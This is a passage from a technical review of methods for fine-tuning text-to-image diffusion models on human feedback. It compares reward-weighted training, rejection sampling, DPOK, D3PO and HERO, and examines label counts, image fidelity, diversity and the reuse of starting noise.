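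The two counts can favour different models because narrow wins add to the vote total but not to the number of strong majorities. Suppose the fine-tuned model wins eight prompts by six votes to three and loses two prompts by eight votes to one. It has 50 of the 90 votes, but the original has the only two strong majorities. A fine-tuned model that usually looks slightly better but occasionally looks much worse would produce this pattern.

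The raters also disagreed with each other much more about fidelity than about alignment. If the ± figures describe variation between raters, some preferred the fine-tuned model on nearly all the seen colour prompts and others on very few. Strongly coloured images could well divide people this way. With so little agreement, the averages could reflect either a moderate gain or a moderate loss.

The raters saw four images at a time for simple prompts about colours, counts and backgrounds, while FID was measured on 40,504 captions about all sorts of scenes. FID also gets worse when a model's images become less varied, which is hard to notice in a set of four. The training could therefore have made the model worse at drawing a busy street or a kitchen even if the raters were divided over its images of red dogs.

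### Choosing among the original model's images

The reward model can also improve results without changing the image model. In rejection sampling, the image model generates more pictures than the user needs, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the best. Lee and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt with the original model and kept the four with the highest reward. The nine raters compared these with four random images from the same model. On 46% of the prompts, at least seven raters preferred the selected images for alignment, close to the 50% for the fine-tuned model. Fidelity did not suffer, as expected, since every image still came from the original model.

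The method works only if the model sometimes gets the prompt right. Counting prompts succeed 36% of the time on average. At that rate, a batch of 16 images includes about six correct ones, and 88% of batches contain at least four. At a 5% success rate, the average batch has less than one correct image, so even a perfect reward model couldn't select four correct images from it.

The selected images also beat the random ones on fidelity, with 39% of the votes to 30% on average. The reward model had learned only from labels on alignment, so either correct images tend to be better formed, or the raters gave credit for correctness when they judged quality. Either way, better alignment alone seems to produce a lead of about nine points on fidelity. The fine-tuned model led the original by the same margin, so its lead probably doesn't mean that training made the images more natural.

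Comparing the fine-tuned model with the selected images removes most of this advantage, since both have been improved on alignment. A strong majority of raters preferred the fine-tuned model on alignment for 20% of the prompts and the selected images for 10%. On fidelity, a strong majority preferred the fine-tuned model for 3% of the prompts and the selected images for 20%, or about 4 prompts against 24. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, and it is the clearest human evidence that the training harmed image quality.

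The loss in image quality was largest when prompts asked for a number of unseen objects, such as wolves or tigers. The fine-tuned model led on alignment by 53% of the votes to 27%, but trailed on fidelity by 26% to 52%.

Rejection sampling takes extra computing for every request. Keeping four images out of 16 means generating four times as many images as are needed and scoring them, and the model never improves. Fine-tuning takes extra computing only once, and generating an image afterwards takes no more than before. The methods can also be combined by selecting among the fine-tuned model's images.

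Using a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Zhang and Liu measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning could be matched by selecting the best of several images from the original model. Picking the best of eight recovered 90% of the gain on five of GenEval's six skills, including counting and colours. For spatial relations it recovered 41%, and even the best of 128 images did not match a single image from the trained model. Zhang and Liu used the same automatic judge to choose the images and to mark them, so selection made no mistakes. The reward model of Lee and colleagues ranked about one pair in five wrongly on unseen prompts, and such errors would reduce the benefit of selection.

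### Visible defects and their likely causes

Lee and colleagues describe three defects in the fine-tuned model's images. For some prompts, the colours were oversaturated and the picture no longer looked like a photograph. The model also sometimes duplicated objects or produced less varied images for the same prompt.

They trace the saturated colours to similar images that scored highly in the training set. A dog that is bright green all over clearly matches "a green colored dog", so labellers checking the colour had good reason to approve it. The duplicates may have a similar cause, since five of the six numbers used in the prompts specified more than one of the same object.

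They suggest that fidelity fell in general because the labellers judged mainly alignment, the labelled images were not varied enough, and the training used only a small part of the pre-training data. Adding web images improved FID, which supports the last explanation. The FID results are also consistent with a lack of variety, although the unlabelled images probably added few new scenes.

Rejection sampling used the same reward model, trained on the same alignment labels, and did not reduce fidelity, so labels that ignore quality are not enough to cause the damage. The damage appears when the image model trains on its own pictures and the reward doesn't fall as they become less natural. Fan and colleagues likewise suspect the fixed set of generated images.

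### Would finer labels have helped?

Lee and colleagues proposed asking raters to look for more kinds of fault, such as oversaturated colours, unrealistic animal anatomy and violations of physics. A reward model trained on these labels could give an image of a garish green dog a lower weight than an image of a natural-looking one.

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (2024), Collins, Kim and colleagues tested whether finer labels produce a better reward model. They used about 5,000 images that people had rated from one to four for overall satisfaction. One reward model learned directly from these coarse ratings. The others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether an image was distorted, photorealistic or true to the objects in the prompt, and then combined them into an overall score.

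The coarse model predicted people's ratings of new images better than the finer model did. It also took much less effort to label for, since 12 attributes would take 12 times the effort if each took the same amount. But when raters compared pictures that the two kinds of reward model had selected, they showed almost no preference. In 194 comparisons with three raters each, they chose the coarse model's picture 25.6% of the time and the finer model's 24.9%, and were unsure 49.5% of the time.

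In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues defined a good image by three attributes, so they knew exactly which ones mattered. Finer labels on these attributes did better than coarse labels. Adding irrelevant attributes helped little, and using only the wrong ones made the predictions much worse. Finer labels can therefore help if the researcher knows which attributes to ask about, which is hard to know for overall taste.

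This is only a partial test of the proposal. The finer labels came from AI models, not people, and the aim was to predict overall satisfaction, whereas Lee and colleagues wanted to remove particular defects. A researcher trying to remove a particular defect knows better what to ask. Raters were least often unsure about distortion, the attribute closest to Lee and colleagues' concern, at 31%, compared with 99% for whether an image was funny. But judging distortion took 56 seconds on average, compared with 18 for brightness.

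*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) comes closer to the original idea. For its dataset, people scored about 18,000 images for plausibility, meaning freedom from visible defects, and marked the faulty regions. The researchers trained a network to predict these labels and used it to improve Muse, Google's image generator. Muse made eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best image for each prompt if that image's predicted plausibility was high enough.

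On 100 new prompts, six raters found the fine-tuned model's image more plausible in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%. Labels about defects can therefore reduce defects on prompts that nobody labelled. The comparison covered only plausibility, so it doesn't show whether alignment changed.

### Reinforcement learning and a penalty on drift

Lee and colleagues also expected reinforcement learning to protect quality better, because the model would train on new images and a penalty could keep it near the original. DPOK, the reinforcement learning method of Fan and colleagues, uses a KL penalty to do this. The drift in finished images is too hard to calculate directly, so DPOK adds up the KL at each denoising step to get an upper limit on it. Each step adds random noise of a fixed size, so each KL term is proportional to the squared distance between the trained and original models'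 predictions. DPOK calculates this distance on images the model is currently making, so the penalty grows as soon as those images begin to drift.

For a fair comparison, Fan and colleagues also tried two versions of a penalty on the reward-weighted loss. The simpler one adds a constant to every reward. With a constant of 2, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 become 2.9 and 2.1, so the good image has only 1.4 times the weight of the bad one instead of nine times. This barely improved how the images looked and tended to lower their ImageReward scores. The other version penalises differences from the original model's predictions on the fixed training images. It reduced the oversaturation, but a penalty strong enough to have a clear effect also lowered the reward considerably.

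Even with the better of these penalties, a program that predicts aesthetic ratings scored images from weighted training lower than DPOK's, and sometimes lower than the original model's. Human raters also preferred DPOK. DPOK's image quality depended on its penalty. When Fan and colleagues removed it for the prompt "A green colored rabbit", reinforcement learning also produced oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes.

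After these single-prompt tests, Fan and colleagues trained on larger sets, without repeating the comparison with weighted training:

| Training prompts | ImageReward, before and after | Aesthetic score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 104 from MS-COCO | 0.22 → 0.55 | 5.39 → 5.43 |
| 183 from DrawBench | 0.13 → 0.58 | 5.31 → 5.35 |

The reward rose and the aesthetic score did not fall. But that score rates one image at a time, so it can't detect a loss of variety, and the paper reports no FID to compare with Lee and colleagues' 16.76. The reward came from ImageReward, and nobody has shown that reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the 27,528 labels would preserve quality equally well.

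Later work on stronger models supports the case for a penalty. *Flow-GRPO* raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%, while four automatic measures of image quality stayed about the same on a separate set of prompts. Training with the penalty took longer but could reach the same reward as training without it. Zhang and Liu tested public versions of the model with a stricter rule that accepts only the exact number of objects. The version trained with the penalty got 91% of images right, and the version trained without it got 92%.

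## D3PO: learning directly from choices between the model's own images

In Lee and colleagues' method, human labels affected the image model only through a reward model. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that doesn't need one, D3PO (Direct Preference for Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization). People judge images that the model has just made, and training changes the denoiser directly to fit those judgements. Most of the experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.5.

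The labels are online, so the labellers have to come back after every round of training to judge images from the updated model.

### Denoising as a chain of decisions

D3PO treats each denoising step as a decision. The state s consists of the prompt, the step number and the partly denoised image. The action a is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in that state. The denoiser predicts the mean of the next image and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a known size, so the policy is a bell curve centred on the prediction.

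The added noise is necessary because a sampler without it would have only one possible action in each state, so training could not make one action more likely than another. It also lets two images with the same starting noise come out different. Yang and colleagues used 20 denoising steps, so each image is the result of 20 decisions.

The reward comes only at the end, so reinforcement learning uses Q(s, a) to value earlier decisions. Q(s, a) is the average final reward if the model takes action a in state s and makes the best choices from then on.

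### From the best policy to a loss on pairs

At each step, D3PO aims to maximise

average of Q(s, a) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the policy of the reference model. This is the usual trade between reward and drift, applied to single steps in place of whole images. Yang and colleagues derive the policy that solves it:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp(Q(s, a)/β)

The best policy is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted in favour of higher-value steps. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to take either of two steps, with values of 0.8 and 0.7. If β is 0.1, as in Yang and colleagues' listed settings, the better step gets 73% of the probability. If β were 1, it would get 52%.

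Solving the formula for Q gives

Q(s, a) = β × log[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

This is why D3PO needs no separate reward model. The value of a step can be read off from how much more likely the trained model is to take it than the reference model. Yang and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the reward model's scores would otherwise go. For a preferred image w and a rejected image l, the loss at one step is

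−log σ(β × log[π(a_w|s_w) / π_ref(a_w|s_w)] − β × log[π(a_l|s_l) / π_ref(a_l|s_l)])

with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Before training, the model and the reference are identical, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubled the probability of the preferred image's step and halved that of the rejected one's, the prediction would rise only to 53%. With so low a β, the loss keeps pushing until the model has moved a long way from the reference.

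Each step follows a bell curve, so a step becomes more probable when the denoiser's prediction moves closer to the image that came next. D3PO moves the prediction closer for the preferred image and further away for the rejected one. The weighted loss of Lee and colleagues did not push the model away from bad images. D3PO's push weakens as the gap between the two images grows, which gives some protection against runaway errors.

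One of two gaps in the derivation is that the Bradley–Terry formula applies to the two images people saw, while Q is an average over all the ways a picture might have turned out. Yang and colleagues argue that substituting Q is accurate when the final reward varies little. This condition is least likely to hold in the first steps, when most of the picture is still undecided.

The other concerns a divisor missing from the formula for π*, which should be divided by a number that depends on the state so that the reweighted probabilities add up to one. *SEE-DPO* (Shekhar, Singh and Zhang, 2024) includes such a divisor in the corresponding formula for whole images, where it cancels out of the loss because both images have the same prompt. In D3PO it also cancels at the first step if both images start from the same noise. From the second step on, the half-finished images differ, so their divisors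 may differ too.

### One choice, twenty training signals

A loss that compared the two complete paths from noise to picture would require holding the calculations for every step in memory at once. Even with LoRA, that takes about 6 gigabytes a step, or more than 100 gigabytes for a path of 20 steps. Yang and colleagues instead updated the model one step at a time, which let them train on four graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each.

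Applying the loss only to the first step would leave the rest of the path unused, and people can't judge the later steps separately because the half-finished images are mostly noise. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that if a person prefers one finished image to another, every step on its path was better than the corresponding step on the other path. They compare this to training game-playing programs by crediting every move in a won game and penalising every move in a lost one.

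With this assumption, each human choice yields 20 comparisons between steps, so the 40,000 choices in the largest experiment yield 800,000 comparisons. But all 20 comparisons from a pair depend on the same choice, so one careless mistake by the rater makes all of them wrong.

Yang and colleagues first tried the loss on goals that a program can measure: a small file size, a large file size and a high predicted aesthetic rating. The program recorded only which image of a pair did better. Training ran for 400 rounds of 80 images, or 32,000 in total, on prompts naming 45 common animals. D3PO did nearly as well as DDPO, a reinforcement learning method that trained on the scores themselves, so discarding the size of each difference did little harm. But the program never made a mistake, and people judged far fewer images in some of the later experiments.

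### When the preferred image had worse steps

The assumption fails when the preferred image is better in one respect but flawed in another. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) shows two images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". People would prefer the one with the right animals in the right places, even though the cat's leg merges into the dog's body. Early denoising steps mostly determine the layout, and later steps the details. D3PO would credit the late steps that produced the merged leg as well as the early steps that got the layout right.

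Luck can also make the worse of two half-finished images produce the better final picture. In *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the quality of a half-finished image depends on all the pictures it could still become, and people see only one of them. Suppose one half-finished hand comes out normal 80% of the time and another 30% of the time. The better one comes out normal and the worse one deformed in 56% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 6%, so about one in ten of the usable labels is wrong for that step. If the chances are 55% and 45%, four in ten are wrong. Ren and colleagues also found such reversals in practice by scoring the clean picture that the denoiser predicts from each half-finished image.

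Such errors average out over many labels, since most labels are still correct. The assumption can therefore be useful even if it isn't true of every step. But averaging takes many labels, so the assumption does the most harm in small experiments.

Ren and colleagues have a second objection, which would apply even if every step had the right label. After the first step, the preferred and rejected images develop from different half-finished images. If a change in the weights affects the model's predictions for both in nearly the same way, part of the update moves the model towards the rejected image. They instead make two candidates from the same half-finished image at every step and rank those.

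People can't do that ranking, so Ren and colleagues use a published reward model. Liang and colleagues also compare candidates step by step, using a network trained on more than 580,000 preference pairs. Both methods avoid D3PO's assumption, but they need the kind of model that D3PO was meant to do without, and they rely on far more labels.

The gain from avoiding the assumption varied with the scoring model. Ren and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with D3PO and with their own method on the 45 animal prompts, using automatic scores in place of human labels. With ImageReward, the average score rose from 0.65 to 0.95 under D3PO and to 1.20 under their method. With PickScore, D3PO scored slightly higher than their method, 20.40 compared with 20.34.

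### How many labels each experiment used

In three of their four experiments with human labels, Yang and colleagues had people mark images that were deformed or unsafe. The model made seven images at a time from the same prompt and starting noise, and the loss treats every unmarked image as better than every marked one. A group with three deformed hands and four normal ones can supply 12 pairs, while a group of seven deformed hands supplies none.

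| Experiment | Prompts | Labels per round | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 1 | 1,000 binary labels | 5 | 5,000 |
| Image safety | 14 | 1,000 binary labels | 10 | 10,000 |
| Prompt alignment | 4,000 per round, from a pool of 10,000 | 4,000 choices | 10 | 40,000 |

The totals assume one recorded verdict for each image or pair. In the alignment experiment, 16 people chose between two images per prompt, making about 2,500 choices each if they shared the work equally. That experiment used more labels than Lee and colleagues' dataset contains, so its results don't show what a few thousand labels can do.

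The fourth experiment used Anything v5, a model that draws anime characters, sometimes with a third leg or a head out of proportion. Yang and colleagues collected 483 illustrations from games, removed those that didn't show a character, and used a program to describe the remaining 442 as lists of tags, which became the prompts. They don't report how many images people judged. The share of deformed figures fell sharply at first and then levelled off.

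The safety experiment used suggestive prompts, such as "provocative art" and "ambiguous beauty", which could produce either harmless or explicit images. One person marked the unsafe images and another checked the marks. Yang and colleagues report that after training, the model consistently produced safe images for these prompts. They don't report whether the safe images still suited the prompts, or whether training changed what the model produced for ordinary requests, such as a portrait or a statue.

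### Prompt alignment against three alternatives

The alignment experiment gives the best evidence for D3PO. In the paper's conference version, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared D3PO with the original model, the reward-weighted method of Lee and colleagues, and ordinary training on the preferred image of each pair. For each of 300 prompts, five raters saw images from all four models and chose the one that best matched the prompt.

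| Training | CLIP score | ImageReward | Preferred by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.7 | 0.04 | 14.7% |
| Preferred images only | 31.0 | 0.08 | 11% |
| Reward weighting | 31.5 | 0.17 | 18.7% |
| D3PO | 31.9 | 0.27 | 55.7% |

The CLIP score here is the cosine similarity multiplied by 100. Each rater chose from four images, so a model no better than the others would get 25%, and 55.7% is a much stronger result than it would be in a contest between two models. The percentages correspond exactly to 167, 56, 44 and 33 of the 300 prompts, so each is probably the share of prompts that model won.

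On those numbers, D3PO's lead is far too large to be chance. Reward weighting won 12 more prompts than the original model and training on preferred images won 11 fewer, but either gap could easily be luck.

An earlier version of the paper directly compares D3PO with the original model, using seven raters and 1,000 prompts. D3PO got 86.8% and the original 8.4%. Both versions of the paper give the same automatic scores for the two models, so these are probably the same models under a different test.

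Training on preferred images raised the CLIP score by only 0.3, and raters saw no benefit. It should have helped more. If 40% of a model's images are good, the better of two is good 64% of the time, so a model that learned to reproduce the preferred images would improve. This kind of training ignores the rejected image and teaches the model to copy the preferred one even when both are bad. D3PO learns from the difference between the two images, which can be informative even when neither is good.

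Imitation doesn't always fail, since training on the best image of each group helped in *Flow-GRPO*. The comparison with reward weighting is also hard to interpret, because Yang and colleagues don't say in their results which reward model it used or how many labels that model was trained on. A weak reward model could account for part of the gap.

The raters' choices in the final test may also reflect how attractive the images were, not just how well they matched the prompt. Yang and colleagues remark that fine-tuning improved both, and attractiveness may have influenced the labellers too.

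### Seen or unseen prompts?

Yang and colleagues don't say whether the 300 test prompts were held out from training. They took the 10,000 training prompts from the collection behind ImageReward, which covers people, animals, art, outdoor scenes and more. If each of the ten rounds drew 4,000 different prompts at random from this pool, only about 60 of the 10,000 would never have been used. If the test prompts came from the same pool, nearly all of them would therefore have been used in training.

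That would matter less here than in an experiment with a single prompt. The model saw each training prompt only about four times on average, with one choice between two images each time, so it had little chance to memorize any particular scene. The result therefore probably comes from changes that help across many prompts, but the paper doesn't test this.

The experiments of Ren and colleagues offer a partial substitute. After training with D3PO on the 45 animal prompts, they tested the model on 500 longer and more complex prompts that it had not seen. Each row of the table shows a separate training run, with the same automatic score supplying the labels and measuring the result:

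| Score | Animal prompts, before and after | Unseen prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic rating | 5.79 → 6.46 | 5.69 → 6.14 |
| ImageReward | 0.65 → 0.95 | −0.04 → 0.11 |
| HPSv2 | 27.51 → 27.80 | 25.79 → 26.09 |
| PickScore | 20.20 → 20.40 | 17.74 → 17.77 |

Some of the gain carried over to unseen prompts in every case, but the amount varied greatly. The aesthetic score kept about two-thirds of its improvement. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so a general change of style is enough to raise it. ImageReward, which depends on the prompt, kept half, and PickScore kept almost nothing. HPSv2 rose as much on the unseen prompts as on the animals. These runs show that D3PO can change a model beyond its training prompts. Each used 10,000 training images and no human labels, so they don't show how far the effect of 40,000 human choices would extend.

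### One prompt and one pose

The hand experiment comes closest to using a few thousand labels. Its only prompt was "1 hand", and the share of normal hands rose clearly over five rounds. In each round, people labeled new images made by the model from the previous round, so their labels also tested that model. With 1,000 images, the measured share has a margin of error of about three percentage points, or somewhat more because images in a group of seven share their starting noise. The improvement is therefore real on new images for this prompt. Nobody tested other prompts, such as a hand holding a cup or a person waving.

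Yang and colleagues also note that the original model often drew hands with too few fingers or strange shapes. After training, some deformities remained, but the hands were mostly open with the fingers spread, and more of them had five fingers.

The success rate could therefore rise without the model getting better at drawing hands. Suppose the original model draws an open hand 30% of the time and gets it right in 60% of cases, and gets other poses right in 20%. Its overall success rate is 32%. If training only made it draw an open hand 90% of the time, the rate would rise to 56%, but the model would be no better at any pose, and a user who asked for a fist would gain nothing. Yang and colleagues didn't report success rates by pose, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a shift towards easier poses.

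None of the experiments with human labels reports FID, the distance between images from the same prompt, or even a simple measure of diversity such as a count of poses before and after training. The CLIP and ImageReward scores can't measure diversity because they rate one image at a time.

There is reason to expect some narrowing. In the experiments with human labels, Yang and colleagues replaced the reference model after each round with the model they had just trained, so the penalty limited the change within each round but not the total change from the original. According to the formula for the best policy, ten rounds that reward the same things with a β of 0.1 have the same effect as one round with a β of 0.01.

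Shekhar and colleagues found that D3PO and similar methods tend to overfit during long training, producing distorted, less varied images, and that a KL penalty reduced the problem without solving it. Their labels came from a reward model, which an image model can exploit in ways that human judges might notice. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that images from the same prompt grow more alike as standard DPO training goes on. D3PO's images of hands fit that pattern, but without a measurement it is impossible to say how much training on the 5,000 labels reduced their variety.

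## HERO: 500 to 1,200 labels on a single prompt

D3PO used 5,000 labels to improve images for one prompt, "1 hand". In *HERO*, Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out to match that result with about a quarter as many labels, and then trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on four other prompts with 512 labels each. Their method works on one prompt at a time. It turns good and bad labels into graded scores, and it starts each new batch of images from the noise that produced good images in the previous batch. Reusing the noise makes the results harder to interpret, because well-chosen noise can raise the success rate even if the model itself has learned little.

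### From good and bad to a graded score

In each round, the model makes 64 images from the prompt, or 128 in the hand experiment. One person marks every image as good or bad and then picks the best of the good ones. A small network learns from these verdicts. It takes the compressed version of an image and turns it into a list of 4,096 numbers, and training arranges these lists so that good images lie near the best one and bad images lie further away. If S is the cosine similarity between two images, the loss for one good and one bad image is

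max(0, S(best, bad) − S(best, good) + 0.5)

If the good image has a similarity of 0.9 to the best image and the bad image has 0.2, the loss is zero and training leaves these similarities unchanged. If the similarities are 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0.3 and training widens the gap between them. (The paper prints the two similarities in the opposite order, which would drive good images away from the best one, so the terms in its formula are presumably distances.) Each image's reward is then its similarity to the best image, and the best image gets a reward of 1.

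Lee and colleagues needed about 23,000 labels for their reward model, partly because it had to score images that nobody had labelled. HERO's network scores only the batch that a person has just judged, so it doesn't need to generalise to new images. However, a person has to judge images in every round of training.

The person doesn't rank the other good images. The network ranks them by how closely they resemble the favourite, so a good image that looks like the favourite gets a higher reward than an equally correct one that looks different. This helps if the favourite has qualities the person wants in every picture. But it also rewards accidental features of the favourite, such as the shape of the vase or the colour of the wall, which could make the images more alike.

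DDPO, the reinforcement learning method that Yang and colleagues used as a baseline for D3PO, trains a LoRA correction with these scores. It raises the probability of the denoising steps that produced an image in proportion to the image's reward, and limits how far one update can move the model from the previous round's version. The loss has no KL penalty to keep the model close to the original over many rounds.

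Hiranaka and colleagues calculated the loss only on the last few denoising steps of each image. In the hand experiment, this cut training time per round from about ten minutes to two and a half.

### Starting from noise that worked

The first batch starts from ordinary random noise. For later batches, HERO draws the starting noise from the neighbourhood of noises that led to good images in the round before:

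β × N(best noise, 0.1) + (1 − β) × average over good images of N(good noise, 0.1)

N(m, 0.1) is a bell curve centred on the saved noise m with a variance of 0.1, and β, usually 0.5, is the share of the batch that starts near the single best noise. If 25 of 64 images were good, 32 images in the next batch start near the best noise, and the other 32 are spread over the noises that produced the 25 good images.

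A variance of 0.1 keeps the new noise very close to the old, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, compared with about zero for two independent noise samples. The resulting pictures tend to share features with the earlier ones, but they aren't copies, because the sampler adds more randomness at every step.

This selection can improve the success rate even if the model's weights don't change. Suppose half of all starting noises give a correct image 60% of the time and the other half 20%, so the model succeeds 40% of the time. Three quarters of the correct images then come from the better half. If nearby noises behave alike, the next batch will be correct 50% of the time and the one after that 56%.

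### Hands with 1,152 labels

For the prompt "1 hand", a person gave 1,152 labels over nine rounds. A hand counted as normal if it had exactly five fingers, one of them a thumb, in a physically possible pose. The original model produced a normal hand in 11.9% of images. HERO reached 34.2%, averaged over eight training runs, and D3PO reached 33.3% with 5,000 labels.

Hiranaka and colleagues took the D3PO figure from the earlier paper rather than training and judging that model themselves. The two teams may have differed in how strictly they judged a finger or a pose, so the fourfold saving in labels is approximate. The count of 1,152 also leaves out the nine choices of a best image. Each choice among 128 images took about ten seconds, as long as 20 ordinary verdicts at half a second each. Counting each choice as 20 labels brings HERO's total to 1,332 and the saving to a factor of 3.8.

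At those speeds, judging images for the whole hand experiment took a person about 11 minutes, and 512 labels on another prompt took about five. That is short enough for one user to adapt a model to a personal request. But two thirds of the hands were still wrong. The paper also doesn't report poses, so part of the gain could come from a shift to easier poses, as with D3PO.

### Four prompts with 512 labels each

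The other prompts required more than the correct object. A single blue rose had to stand in a vase. A black cat had to sit inside a cardboard box without its body passing through the sides. A narcissus had to be the flower, not the youth of Greek myth, and its reflection had to match the scene. Mountains had to appear through a train window, without showing the outside of the train.

Three people each trained their own version of every model, giving 64 verdicts in each of eight rounds. They then judged 64 images from the final round. The table also includes three alternatives that need fewer new labels or none:

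| Prompt | Original model | Rewritten prompt | DreamBooth, four images | PickScore as reward | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rose | 35.4% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Black cat | 42.2% | 36.5% | 45.3% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| Narcissus | 40.6% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 61.5% | 91.2% |
| Mountains | 41.2% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 37.5% | 99.5% |

HERO had the highest average on every prompt. Results for the rose and the cat varied considerably between the three people, with standard deviations of 11.5 and 13 points. The same people supplied the labels and judged the results, which makes sense if the goal is to satisfy one user but is weaker evidence that others would see the same improvement.

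The original model already succeeded more than a third of the time on all four prompts, so the first batch of 64 roses would have contained about 23 correct ones. Hiranaka and colleagues state that HERO needs some correct images to begin with. If every image for a prompt fails, HERO has no best image to work from. They say HERO aims to make correct images more frequent, not to produce images the model never could. Zhang and Liu later measured this sharpening in reinforcement learning on other models.

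The scores date from the time of Stable Diffusion v1.5, and few people would now need 512 labels to generate one blue rose. Labels are still useful for teaching a personal taste, which even a stronger model can't infer from a short prompt.

### What grading added to plain verdicts

To find out whether the small network was worth having, Hiranaka and colleagues trained on the narcissus prompt with several kinds of reward, using 512 labels for each, and judged 200 images from each resulting model:

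| Reward | Correct images |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40% |
| 1 for good, 0 for bad | 78% |
| Similarity to the average good image, without the learned network | 76% |
| Similarity to the average good image, with the network | 82% |
| Similarity to the best image, with the network | 91% |

Good-or-bad labels, combined with HERO's reuse of noise, account for 38 of the 51 points gained. The graded reward adds the other 13, more than chance variation across 200 test images could easily explain. The network's contribution is less certain. With the average good image as the target, the network raised the result from 76% to 82%, which could be due to chance. Using the best image as the target instead added another nine points.

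These comparisons cover a single prompt, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs for them. On the rose and cat prompts, results differed by more than ten points between people using the same method, so the size of the advantage could change with another prompt or another person.

Choosing a favourite may help because a zero-or-one reward gives a barely acceptable narcissus the same score as an excellent one. The choice takes a few seconds per round and identifies which of the good images training should favour most.

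### Cheaper ways to get the same picture

GPT-4 wrote the new prompts when asked to enhance each original for Stable Diffusion. For the mountains, its version described the window frame and the reflections of the carriage in the glass. That alone raised the success rate from 41.2% to 93.8%, and HERO's rate with 512 labels was less than six points higher. The model could already draw a train window and apparently needed only a more explicit prompt.

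Rewriting the prompt made the results worse on three of the five prompts. The new hand prompt specified five fingers, yet the share of normal hands fell from 11.9% to 7.5%. The enhanced narcissus and cat prompts also added scenery and lighting unrelated to the original faults. Hiranaka and colleagues tried only one simple rewriting request, so a patient user might do better. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) takes prompt rewriting further by asking the user visual questions chosen to reveal what a better prompt should contain.

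DreamBooth is designed to reproduce a particular subject. It fine-tunes a model on a handful of pictures and ties what it learns to a new word, so that a user can ask for "[V] flower" and get something like the flower in the pictures. It also trains on 100 ordinary images of the general class to keep the model from forgetting other flowers. Here each person chose the four best images from the first batch, and DreamBooth trained on those.

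DreamBooth reached 85.4% on the narcissus prompt, close to HERO. The wording mattered a great deal. In a separate test, seven of eight combinations of training and generation prompts gave between 84% and 96%, and the other gave 43%. With four pictures, DreamBooth also produced normal hands 28% of the time, six points below HERO with 1,152 labels. It did much worse on the rose and the cat, where it often got the colour or the number of roses wrong. Learning what four pictures have in common may not be enough when the prompt asks for an exact count or depends on how two objects fit together. Hiranaka and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved DreamBooth's results.

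For the PickScore column, the researchers ran DDPO for 50 rounds with PickScore in place of a person. PickScore had learned from 584,000 preference pairs, yet on each of these prompts it did worse than 512 labels given for that prompt. On the mountain prompt it also did worse than the untrained model. The researchers suggest that people usually prefer a landscape without a window in front of it, so the general preference worked against this request.

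An even simpler option is to make several images and keep the best. At the original model's success rates, four independent attempts produce at least one correct image 83% to 89% of the time, depending on the prompt, so someone who wants a single picture of a blue rose has little reason to train anything. HERO makes more sense for someone who needs many pictures from the same prompt and doesn't want to sort through each batch.

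### Did the weights learn, or was it the noise?

The final images started from saved noise, so the success rates in the table reflect both the changes in the weights and a better choice of starting point. The paper does not report success rates for the trained weights with fresh noise or for the original weights with the saved noise, and both would be needed to separate the two effects.

The paper does report a test, on the cat prompt, of a version of HERO that always started from fresh noise. The sentence describing the result is garbled, but Hiranaka and colleagues present the result as evidence for saved noise, so the success rate must have grown slowly or hardly at all. This suggests that 512 labels would have produced little improvement through the weights alone. The test isn't conclusive, because saved noise also gives training more good images to learn from, and a model trained with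 saved noise might keep some of its gain when it starts from fresh noise.

*All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) offers some independent evidence of how much the choice of starting noise matters. It reports that certain starting noises lead to particular layouts, and that some layouts give correct counts and positions more reliably than others. Using only the reliable noises improved accuracy by 6% in both Stable Diffusion and another model, PixArt-α, without any training. HERO selects noise for one specific prompt over several rounds, so it could well gain more.

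The shortened loss is also evidence for the noise explanation on some tasks. It leaves out the early steps, which mostly determine the layout, and therefore whether a picture has one rose or two. But the LoRA correction applies at every step, so training on the late steps can still change what the model does in the early ones.

The same uncertainty affects HERO's two tests on new prompts. In the first, two people had each trained a model on the mountain prompt, one preferring green scenery and the other snow. In the sample images for a new prompt, "hiker watching beautiful mountains from the top of a hill", the first person's model produced green hills and the second's produced snowy peaks. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

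For the second test, Hiranaka and colleagues trained a model on the single prompt "sexy", with labels that favored images without nudity. They then tested it on the 14 suggestive prompts from D3PO's safety experiment, which HERO had not trained on. The share of safe images rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. D3PO had trained on those 14 prompts, with 10,000 labels.

Both tests again used the saved noise. Noise that produced a pale, snowy landscape under one prompt may also tend to produce pale landscapes under a similar one, and noise that led to a clothed figure or a close-up of a face may do the same under several suggestive prompts. The paper proves that a finished image retains some information from its starting noise, but doesn't show how strong the effect is. The tests therefore establish that the trained model and its saved noise work together on related prompts, but not that the weights had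 acquired a general preference for snow or for safety.

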